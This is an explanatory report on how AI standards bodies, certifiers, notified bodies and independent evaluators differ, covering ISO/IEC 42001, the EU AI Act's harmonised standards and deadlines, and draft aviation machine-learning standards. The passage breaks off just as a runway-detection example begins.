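# AI standards bodies and independent evaluation protocols: where they compete and how they can work together

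## What do standards, certification and independent evaluation each do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) standards are published documents that set out agreed requirements for AI systems, or agreed methods for building and testing them. Standards bodies write them. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work by formal consensus among their national members. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Laboratories, auditors and certification companies check whether standards are met. Their industry is large and much older than AI standards, and it also checks products such as toys, lifts and pacemakers.

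Independent evaluation of AI developed mostly outside standards and certification. Independent evaluators are public institutes, non-profit groups, academics and companies that test AI models they did not build and do not sell. They try to find out what a model can do, how often it fails and how easily someone could misuse it. They follow evaluation protocols, which set out the whole test procedure, from the questions and prompts to the scoring and the report. A hospital or an airline might rely on an evaluator's report or a certifier's certificate, and people in both fields speak of "testing" and "assurance", but the two documents support quite different conclusions.

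### Five jobs

A standards body's job is only to write requirements. ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with them. A firm that calls itself "certified by ISO" has, at best, a certificate from another organization saying that it meets an ISO standard.

Testing laboratories, inspection bodies and certification bodies check whether the requirements are met, a process called conformity assessment. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 17000, defines it as a demonstration that an object meets stated requirements. A laboratory follows a fixed procedure to measure something, such as how much current leaks from a device or how many tumours a program finds in a set of images. A certification body weighs such results together with documents and site visits, and issues a certificate if it decides that they show the requirements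 are met.

Accreditation bodies examine whether a laboratory or certification body is competent to do particular kinds of assessment, and formally recognise those that are. ISO advises customers to look for accreditation, but adds that a certification body without it may still be reputable.

Regulators enforce the law and can order a product off the market, but they differ in how much of the checking they delegate. For example, HLTH's *Median Technologies' eyonis® LCS Receives CE Marking Following FDA Clearance* (2026) reported that eyonis LCS, a program that looks for lung nodules on CT scans, entered two markets in 2026. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency, cleared the program itself. In the European Union, a French notified body, GMED, certified it. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out third-party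 assessments under EU product law. It can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but public authorities police the market.

The fifth job, testing a model to learn what it does, belongs to the independent evaluator and does not fit neatly with the others. ISO defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure, which AI evaluators do. Conformity assessment also needs a requirement stated in advance. An evaluator who measures how often a chatbot invents drug interactions may have no such requirement, because nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate. If a law or a developer sets a threshold beforehand, the same experiment can serve as a conformity test.

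One organisation can work on standards and also provide certification. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, is the United Kingdom's national standards body and also sells certification. According to the think tank CEPA, the UK Accreditation Service accredited BSI in January 2026 to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

### Who assesses, and what they assess

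Assessors also differ in their relationship to what they assess. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, like a hospital that tries out a tool before buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches*, an American guide, states that makers, buyers and independent laboratories can all run tests, but that only third parties can certify or accredit. A maker's own statement that its product conforms is called a declaration.

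In ISO's vocabulary, an outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. On that reading, a contractor who attacks a chatbot on the developer's instructions performs a first-party test, even if the developer calls it something else. The vocabulary also lists regulators and consumer groups among second parties because they represent users. A government institute that tests AI models might therefore be a second party in ISO's terms, though most people in AI would call its work third-party testing.

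Then there is the matter of what the requirements apply to.

- **An organisation.** A management-system standard governs how an organisation runs its processes. ISO 9001 does this for quality in general and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI.
- **A product.** The requirements concern the thing itself: what it must do and which hazards it must avoid.
- **A person.** An inspector or a welder can hold a certificate of competence.
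- **A test method.** ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, deals with how to measure the performance of programs that sort things into classes. A method standard makes results comparable, and it need not contain a pass mark.

People often mistake certification of an organisation for certification of its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. According to CEPA, these confirm that each company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but do not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. The same confusion arose much earlier with laboratories. ILAC (2016), then the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories, warned that an ISO 9001 certificate does not show that a laboratory is technically competent. A laboratory can keep excellent records and still run a bad test. Accreditation goes further.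 According to the US standards institute NIST, it covers, among other things, the competence of staff, the validity of test methods and the calibration of equipment.

### The ISO/IEC 17000 family

A family of standards numbered in the 17000s sets rules for the assessors themselves. iTeh's *ISO/CASCO*, a catalogue of the work of ISO's committee on conformity assessment, gives the scope of most of them. These five come up most often in discussions of AI.

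| Standard | Whose work it governs |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Providers of proficiency testing |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies |

In proficiency testing, a provider sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. A laboratory whose result is far from the rest is expected to explain why.

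Certification relies on layers of standards. If a company wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its auditor must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to every certifier of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for auditing the management of AI. The accreditation body that vets the auditor must follow ISO/IEC 17011. One international organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, sits above the national accreditation bodies. It took over the roles of two older forums, including ILAC, on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

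ISO/IEC 17065 is the key standard for AI products. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, identifies it as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk systems under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. ISO/IEC 17065 dates from 2012, and a revision is well advanced. The German standards body DIN took comments on the final draft until 28 October 2026.

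### An X-ray reader goes through certification

Vara, a company in Berlin, sells software that reads mammograms. On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced a certificate under the EU's Medical Device Regulation for what it calls autonomous triage. If the software classifies the images from an examination as clearly normal, it may report the examination as normal without a radiologist looking at it. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination.

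To get such a certificate, the maker first writes a statement of the product's intended use. An earlier listing of Vara's product on Grand Challenge gave its certified purpose as aiding the assessment of breast images. Closing a case on its own is a different purpose, so Vara needed certification for it. The intended use also helps determine the risk class. Vara's device is in class IIb, the second highest of four, so it needs a notified body. CEN-CENELEC point out that most medical software needs one too, because the current regulation puts most of it in class IIa or above.

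The notified body mainly examines whether the maker uses state-of-the-art processes to develop the software and monitor it after sale, rather than testing the program on X-rays and counting its mistakes. CEN-CENELEC trace this practice to the older European directives on medical devices, under which notified bodies reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so checks on the finished product give too little assurance. The present regulation allows other routes, but CEN-CENELEC know of no software maker that takes them, so Vara very probably took the usual one, an assessment of its quality system and of the device's technical file, including clinical evidence. The AI Act will give notified bodies more power. In the version that CEN-CENELEC reviewed, a notified body that is dissatisfied with the maker's tests must run its own, and as a last resort it can obtain access to the trained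 model.

The procedure ends when the notified body issues a certificate. Based on that certificate, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. A reader may infer that an outside body with access to the maker's files judged the device, and the maker's way of working, to meet the law's requirements for the stated use. That judgment is very useful because few outsiders see those files.

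It does not give a number, which most readers would want. The large study that Vara cites, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the comparison group. But The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested radiologists working with AI support, whereas the new certificate is for software working without them. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so the groups were not randomised. These limitations do not make the certificate unsound, since the notified body may well have seen better evidence. However, the public has not seen such evidence, and Vara has not named the notified body.

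### A language model in a hospital meets an outside evaluator

The same hospital might also use an assistant that runs on a general-purpose language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to respond to whatever a user types. Staff would use it to summarise records and draft letters, and sooner or later somebody would ask it about a dose. This example is invented, but in the same week as Vara's announcement, The Next Web reported that Healthwatch, a patients' watchdog in England, had found AI note-taking tools entering wrong diagnoses in health service records.

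A certifier would have trouble assessing the model because its developer built it for general use and may have stated no medical purpose to check it against. If the company that sells the assistant claims a medical purpose, the assistant may itself become a medical device, with its own technical file and notified body, but the model underneath still serves many other products.

An outside evaluator starts with a question, such as how often the model gives advice that would harm a patient. The evaluator might write 500 test questions with clinicians' help, put them to one version of the model under fixed settings, and have clinicians grade the answers. Some of the effort goes into elicitation, which means getting the model to show the full ability that the test is meant to measure. A clumsy prompt can make a capable model look incompetent or a dangerous one look harmless.

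An evaluation ends with a report, which might record 15 harmful answers out of 500, or 3%. Accounting for sampling error alone, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.8% to 4.9%. A reader can infer that this version of the model, with these prompts and settings, gives harmful answers about that often to similar questions.

Tidy examination questions like these may be a poor guide to how the model handles a nurse's questions on a ward full of half-finished notes. Evaluators call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. The hospital's assistant also adds instructions, filters and a search through patient records to the model, and any of these could raise or lower the error rate. The model has neither passed nor failed, since three per cent might be better or worse than a tired junior doctor manages, and no authority has to act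 on the result. Still, the evaluation gives readers a figure they can dispute, which Vara's certificate does not.

### Safety-critical uses, and why machine learning is hard to assess

A use is safety-critical when a failure could kill or seriously injure people. Many definitions also include serious damage to property or the environment. The term describes the use more than the program. For example, a hospital might use the same model to draft its canteen menu and to suggest doses of a blood thinner, but only the dosing is safety-critical.

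For conventional software in such uses, assessors rely on written records. Engineers write down what the system must do. An infusion pump, for instance, must stop and sound an alarm when it detects air in the line. They turn each requirement into a design and then code, and write a test for it. A reviewer can then trace any line of code to its requirement, and any requirement to its test. This proves less than it seems to, since nobody can test every input, but the reviewer can read the program and reason about the untested inputs.

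In machine learning, a requirement can't be traced far into the program. No one can write down what a tumour looks like in every breast, so developers collect labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the program's outputs mostly match the labels. The data take the place of a specification. No single number corresponds to a requirement, and running every line of code in a test reveals little, because much the same lines run whether the program finds the tumour or misses it.

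The assessor therefore has to rely on statistics, and showing the reliability needed for safety-critical uses takes many tests. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/*n*. A thousand runs without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 0.3%. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million takes about three million such runs, all representative of real use, and strictly speaking a retrained model needs a completely new set.

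The word "representative" in that sentence is hard to satisfy, because a new scanner or a different patient population can lower a program's accuracy even if its code hasn't changed. Some makers respond by continuing the assessment after sale. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* describes how Vara's monitoring system tracks changes in X-ray hardware and daily performance indicators at each site, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists when the figures leave set limits. Vara credits its certification more to this monitoring system than to the model. In several industries, developers combine different kinds of evidence like these into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

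An X-ray reader is still the easier of the two hospital products to assess. It takes one kind of image and returns one of a few possible results, and for many patients a biopsy or a later scan eventually shows whether the result was right. The language model accepts any text, many different answers may be acceptable, and rewording a question can change the answer. The developer may also replace the model next month. Someone has to decide what counts as a failure and which questions belong in the sample before failures can be counted.

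## Which general AI standards exist, and how do they gain legal force in Europe?

Several organisations write AI standards meant for any industry, called horizontal standards. Most describe how a company should organise its work or how to measure something, while the company or a regulator decides how good the result must be. The standards are voluntary, but the European Union (EU) gives a legal advantage to companies that follow certain European ones.

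### Who writes the standards, and who votes

| Organisation | Who decides | A general AI document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, one vote per participating country | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages AI |
| JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC | European national standards bodies, with larger countries' votes counting for more | EN 18286 (2026) | Quality management under the AI Act |
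| ETSI, a European body for telecommunications standards | Its members, including companies, for specifications; national bodies for full European standards | TS 104 223 (2025) | Basic security measures for AI models and systems |
| IEEE, an engineers' association | Members of its standards association who join the ballot | IEEE 7001 (2021) | Levels of transparency in autonomous systems |
| ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency | Governments, with companies taking part | Y.3172 (2019) | How to fit machine learning into telecommunications networks |
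| NIST, a US government institute | Nobody votes; NIST consults the public and publishes | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | How an organisation identifies, measures and manages AI risks |
| ANSI, the private coordinator of US standards | ANSI approves standards from American bodies that it accredits | None of its own | ANSI also casts the US vote at ISO |

IEEE 7001 comes closest to a product test, though it does not grade accuracy. It defines levels of transparency that an assessor can check in the finished system, for example by testing whether a user can find out why a robot did something.

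National standards bodies, not companies, vote in SC 42 and JTC 21. An engineer who wants to change a draft joins a committee at their national body, such as DIN in Germany, which sends in comments. SC 42 approves an international standard if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

SC 42 is the most productive of these groups. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in development as of July 2026. At that time, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35. The topics of SC 42's standards include vocabulary, data quality, bias and the robustness of neural networks, and the group is now writing a series on testing. One of JTC 21's first full European standards sets out the competence a professional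 AI ethicist needs.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best known of SC 42's standards because companies can be certified to it. A company first decides which of its activities the management system covers. It then writes an AI policy, names the people responsible, and assesses its AI risks and how its systems could affect people outside the company. An annex lists controls, such as recording where training data came from, and the company states which it applies and why it omits the rest. Staff then audit the system, managers review the results, and the company corrects any problems.

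ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, covers one part of this work, the impact assessment. It guides a company through describing a system, its intended uses and foreseeable misuses, the people it may affect, and the benefits and harms they may experience. It contains recommendations rather than requirements, so companies cannot be certified against it.

Neither standard sets a performance threshold for a model. Suppose the hospital assistant described earlier gives harmful answers to 3% of test questions. Under ISO/IEC 42001, its maker needs a process for testing the assistant and acting on the results, and an auditor checks that the process exists and that staff follow it. The maker could set its own limit at 1% or 5% and earn the same certificate. An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 would describe what a wrong dose could do to a patient, but the maker would still have to choose the maximum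 error rate.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that horizontal standards cannot set meaningful thresholds for every sector because the tolerable error rate depends on the use. A filter for online comments can have a miss rate that nobody would accept in a diagnostic tool. They propose two layers. A general robustness standard would define families of tests, such as tests of how a system handles unfamiliar data. A clinical standard would then apply those tests and add minimum detection rates, while a rail standard would set quite different limits. Laboratories could reuse the same methods and tools across industries. The drawback is that nobody can pass or fail a system until both layers exist, yet in the meantime a company can advertise that it meets the general layer.

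Even general AI standards are hard to write, because a model can give different outputs when run twice on the same input, so two competent laboratories may get different results. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories should have to show that the measured property stays stable under controlled changes in conditions, rather than reproduce identical outputs. They would also report confidence intervals and the variation across runs and hardware.

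### From a Commission request to a legal presumption

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. This approach comes from product safety, and *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts the AI Act in this respect with other EU digital laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. The Act states in general terms what a high-risk AI system must achieve, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and harmonised standards supply the engineering detail. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first to complete the whole procedure for the AI Act.

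The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the first deadline was April 2025, and the two bodies missed it. The Commission issued a new request on 23 June 2025 to match the final text of the Act, and the two bodies also missed its deadline of 31 August 2025.

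The European Commission's new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten topics and asks for test methods and objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. On accuracy, the standards must require providers (the companies that put AI systems on the market) to choose, declare and validate suitable measures and levels. The standards bodies are to define measures and levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified", so even a finished accuracy standard may leave many of the numbers to the provider.

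**Drafting.** JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and look for problems early, but do not draft the text. The Commission also examines each requested draft before it goes out for comment, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported.

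The national bodies then hold a public enquiry, in which they publish the draft, collect comments and vote on it. For EN 18286 this took twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

Every harmonised standard has an Annex Z that matches its clauses to articles of the law. In its request, the Commission requires this annex to list any legal requirements that the standard leaves out. If a definition in the standard differs from the Act's, the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the matching. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the legal benefit and makes lawsuits more likely.

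**Formal vote.** National bodies normally vote again on the final text. In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip this vote for delayed standards that did well at the enquiry. It also asked for small groups of experts already active in the work to finish the drafts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders.

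That reply is only partly convincing. When JTC 21 skips the final vote, it leaves the enquiry comments for the next version of the standard, so companies use the uncorrected text in the meantime even if a critic is right. The national bodies did hold a formal vote on EN 18286, however, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's record of the standard. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer group ANEC, whose experts had worked on the standard from the beginning, welcomed its approval.

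After CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, the Commission reviews whether its content meets the law's requirements and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Its citation took legal effect on 14 October 2026 through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

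**Presumption of conformity.** From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. A company can instead show compliance in its own way, but it then has to defend its whole approach. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that this legal role creates an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. Transparency about how committees write them remains contested, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to act in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

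### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 could have saved time, since CEN can adopt ISO standards unchanged, but the Commission decided that its goals and definitions did not fit the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. For example, ISO's management standards define risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, which includes risks to a company's own objectives. The Commission's request defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A biased hiring tool could pose a large risk to the applicants it rejects even if the risk to its maker's business is small.

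BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compared the requirements of Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management.

| What Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design checks and testing for each AI system | General rules for making products | Requirements for processes, with controls the company selects |
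| Procedures for managing data | Nothing | Controls the company selects |
| Monitoring systems after sale | Nothing | Review of the organisation's own performance |
| Reporting serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dealing with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing | Nothing |

BSI sells standards and certification, so it has a commercial reason to stress the gaps, but the Commission reached much the same view. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably done some of the work for EN 18286, but the certificate doesn't cover duties that apply after something goes wrong, such as reporting a serious incident.

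EN 18286 is also a standard for organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. The standard's presumption of conformity covers Article 17, so a company can meet EN 18286 in full and still have to show that its system is accurate, robust and secure enough under other articles of the Act.

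### The missing standards and the new deadlines

According to the European Parliament's research note, the other requested standards were still in development in October 2026. The list below matches the ten topics in the Commission's request with the major projects on the Luxembourg data sheet. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Requested topic | Article of the AI Act | Document |
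|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Quality and governance of data | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| Record keeping | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision |
| Robustness | 15 | No major project with robustness in its title |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
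| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

A presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) projected that the standards would be delivered in the second half of 2026. To speed up the work, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC had already stopped JTC 21 from starting projects unrelated to the request. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may well have to extend or replace it.

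Lawmakers responded by postponing the deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, attributes the delay to the late standards and to many countries being slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies they need. The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, 16 months later than planned. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing safety laws, a year later than planned.

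These dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are technical rules it issues itself and which also give a presumption of conformity. In October 2026 it proposed clearer rules for using them and measures to cut the average time for producing a European standard from six years to four (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Common specifications would be quicker because they skip the national votes, but the Commission would need to find the engineering expertise that JTC 21 gets from its members.

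The delay also lets more systems avoid the new requirements for a time. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption for software that its maker retrains regularly therefore depends on what counts as a significant change.

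The ten topics concern high-risk systems. By October 2026, the Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models, such as the language model that the hospital assistant is built on. The Commission points the makers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. A system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This applies if the AI is a product covered by one of the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment. Under the 2026 amendment, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component,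 unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The Act does not send every high-risk system to an outside assessor.

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider |
| Listed biometric uses, such as recognising faces at a distance | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
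| Products such as toys, lifts and medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law |
| Products such as cars, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery (Annex I, Section B) | Whoever the sector's rules name; the AI requirements enter through those rules |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the Act's other requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to see this documentation before the system goes on sale, although an authority can demand it later.

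For products in Section A, the Act adds its requirements to an existing assessment. If a company releases a new mammogram reader like Vara's after August 2028, its notified body would examine the data, logging, human oversight and accuracy under the AI Act in the same procedure as the medical evidence. The company could include the Article 17 duties in its existing quality system, and the notified body could also use the testing powers described earlier.

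Makers of some other products may not need a notified body. The law on toys, for example, lets manufacturers assess their own toys if harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements. The 2026 amendment confirms that adding high-risk AI does not remove this option, but the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems.

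EN 18286 does not cover those technical requirements, so neither the toy maker nor the maker of a face recognition system can yet use harmonised standards to qualify for self-assessment. Both will need a notified body if the missing standards are not ready when the rules apply and the Commission issues no common specifications. Late standards could therefore send more work to notified bodies, which are also behind schedule. A company that screens job applicants would assess itself with or without standards.

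### Are they the right assessors for AI?

A notified body for lifts knows about cables and brakes, but it may employ nobody who can tell whether a training set contains too few older people or how an attacker could fool a camera. The 2026 amendment lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack as risks specific to AI, and the older product laws were written mainly to address other risks. The usual procedure may not suit these AI risks either, because an assessment of a maker's quality system and technical file, which Vara very probably went through, need not include an independent test of the program. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that if sector authorities and digital technology authorities divide the work, each may assume that the other is checking a particular risk.

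Supporters of the present arrangement reasonably reply that the harm from a wrong output depends on the product. An experienced medical device assessor knows what happens to a patient after a missed tumour. A separate AI assessor would lack that knowledge and would repeat much of the paperwork. The Act also requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and to have staff with relevant knowledge of AI.

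The amendment makes that demand more specific by adding a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess. A body applying to assess software like Vara's would need the code for medical devices, and could need another for systems that process images and video. Generative AI has a separate code, and AI agents fall under one for emerging technologies, so a body that has shown competence with image recognition could not automatically assess a chatbot. Whether this works depends on how strictly national authorities examine the applications.

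Bodies that already assess products under Section A may temporarily check AI requirements without a separate designation under the AI Act, if an authority has already assessed their independence and competence against certain of the Act's criteria. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028, and the amendment's preamble describes the arrangement as lasting 18 months. On that reading, it ends about six months before the product rules take effect, so it mainly helps companies that want an early assessment. The larger risk is that many bodies could be awaiting designation in 2028, leaving manufacturers waiting for assessments.

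The objection is harder to answer for hiring, credit and education, where providers assess their own systems. The preamble to the original Act explains that professional certifiers have experience in product safety and that the risks here are of a different kind. It describes limiting third-party assessment as appropriate for at least an initial phase. This is a fair reason not to have product-safety certifiers assess CV-sorting software, but it does not show that a company will look hard for discrimination in its own product, and rejected applicants can rarely see enough to find it themselves. The main outside check in these areas comes from authorities that act after the product is on sale.

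By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where companies can skip particular AI Act requirements for products in Section A because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The amendment forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection. Medical device law already has detailed rules on risk management, so the case for removing some duplication there is plausible. The case is weaker for bias in training data, which few product laws address directly.

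## How do aviation standards assess machine learning?

For aircraft, as for some other products, AI requirements come through the sector's own safety rules. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. As of early December 2026 it is still a draft, but it goes much further than the general AI standards in tying the evidence about a system to the harm the system could do.

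### Assurance levels

An aircraft maker must convince a regulator that a design is safe before an airline can fly it. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Aviation law contains little detail on how to write software, so companies follow industry standards that the regulators accept. For large aeroplanes, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists ARP4754A for developing systems, ARP4761 for assessing their safety, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

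Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions of the aircraft's systems, work out what would happen if each one failed, and grade the severity of the worst effect. That grade sets the development assurance level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, perhaps with serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
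| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or a little more work |
| E | No effect on safety |

DO-178C sets more objectives for software at higher levels, with 26 at level D, 62 at level C and 71 at level A. The level describes how carefully people developed and checked the software, not its failure rate.

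### Where the software standards fail

DO-178C sets formal objectives for the tracing described earlier, from requirement to code to test. Developers also record which code the tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. If no test reaches a statement, the developers may have forgotten a test, or the program may contain code that no requirement calls for.

Neither requirements tracing nor test coverage works as a check on a trained neural network. Developers cannot trace a requirement such as "find the runway in haze" to particular parameters. A coverage record shows little about how thorough the testing was. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

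The three engineers, who work for helicopter and avionics companies, also describe a problem that arises after training. Developers train a model on powerful computers and then move it to a much smaller computer on the aircraft, which can slightly change the model's behaviour. SAE and EUROCAE had already agreed that the old methods were insufficient. Their joint statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), outlined what a new standard would need.

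### The draft standard

The committee described its seventh draft to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft keeps the existing standards and adds a layer between the system and its software and hardware. This layer covers the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Developers assess the constituent as a single unit. In a camera system, it might include the code that crops the image, the network, and the code that turns the network's output into a position. If the cropping code cuts off half the runway, the position will be wrong even if the network is excellent.

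Developers derive the constituent's requirements from those of the whole system. Performance requirements state how accurate the outputs must be and how often. Data requirements state which conditions the examples must cover and how accurate their labels must be. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the work that follows as a W, made of two Vs. In the first V, the team collects data, trains the model, and checks both against the requirements. In the second, it turns the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft, following DO-178C and DO-254 as usual, and tests the result in the larger system.

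The severity of a failure determines which objectives the team must meet and what evidence it must produce. The pass mark comes from the system's requirements, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 a maker can choose its own error limit. An aviation company whose model has a 5% error rate can set 5% as the limit only if it shows that the figure is compatible with the hazard assessment.

According to a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds, so a model can count as correct even if it gets some images wrong, as long as its error rate stays within the limit.

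The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the model must not keep learning in service. It goes no higher than level C, or the corresponding levels for air traffic control equipment, so a company cannot use it if the hazard assessment gives level A or B. The committee has also left information security and human factors for separate work.

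The cap on severity is sensible. Regulators' guidance expects a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, by the 3/*n* rule given earlier. Reviewers of ordinary software can make up for missing tests by reading the design, but the committee has not agreed on what could replace that reading for neural networks at the top two levels.

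### A camera that finds the runway

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing among the agency's examples of machine learning in aviation. According to *LARD* (2023), which introduced a set of runway images for research, the company Daedalean has published reports with the FAA and EASA on visual landing. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a related system that reads the signs beside runways, and presents it as certifiable at level C. The example below follows the steps in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), but its system and figures are hypothetical.

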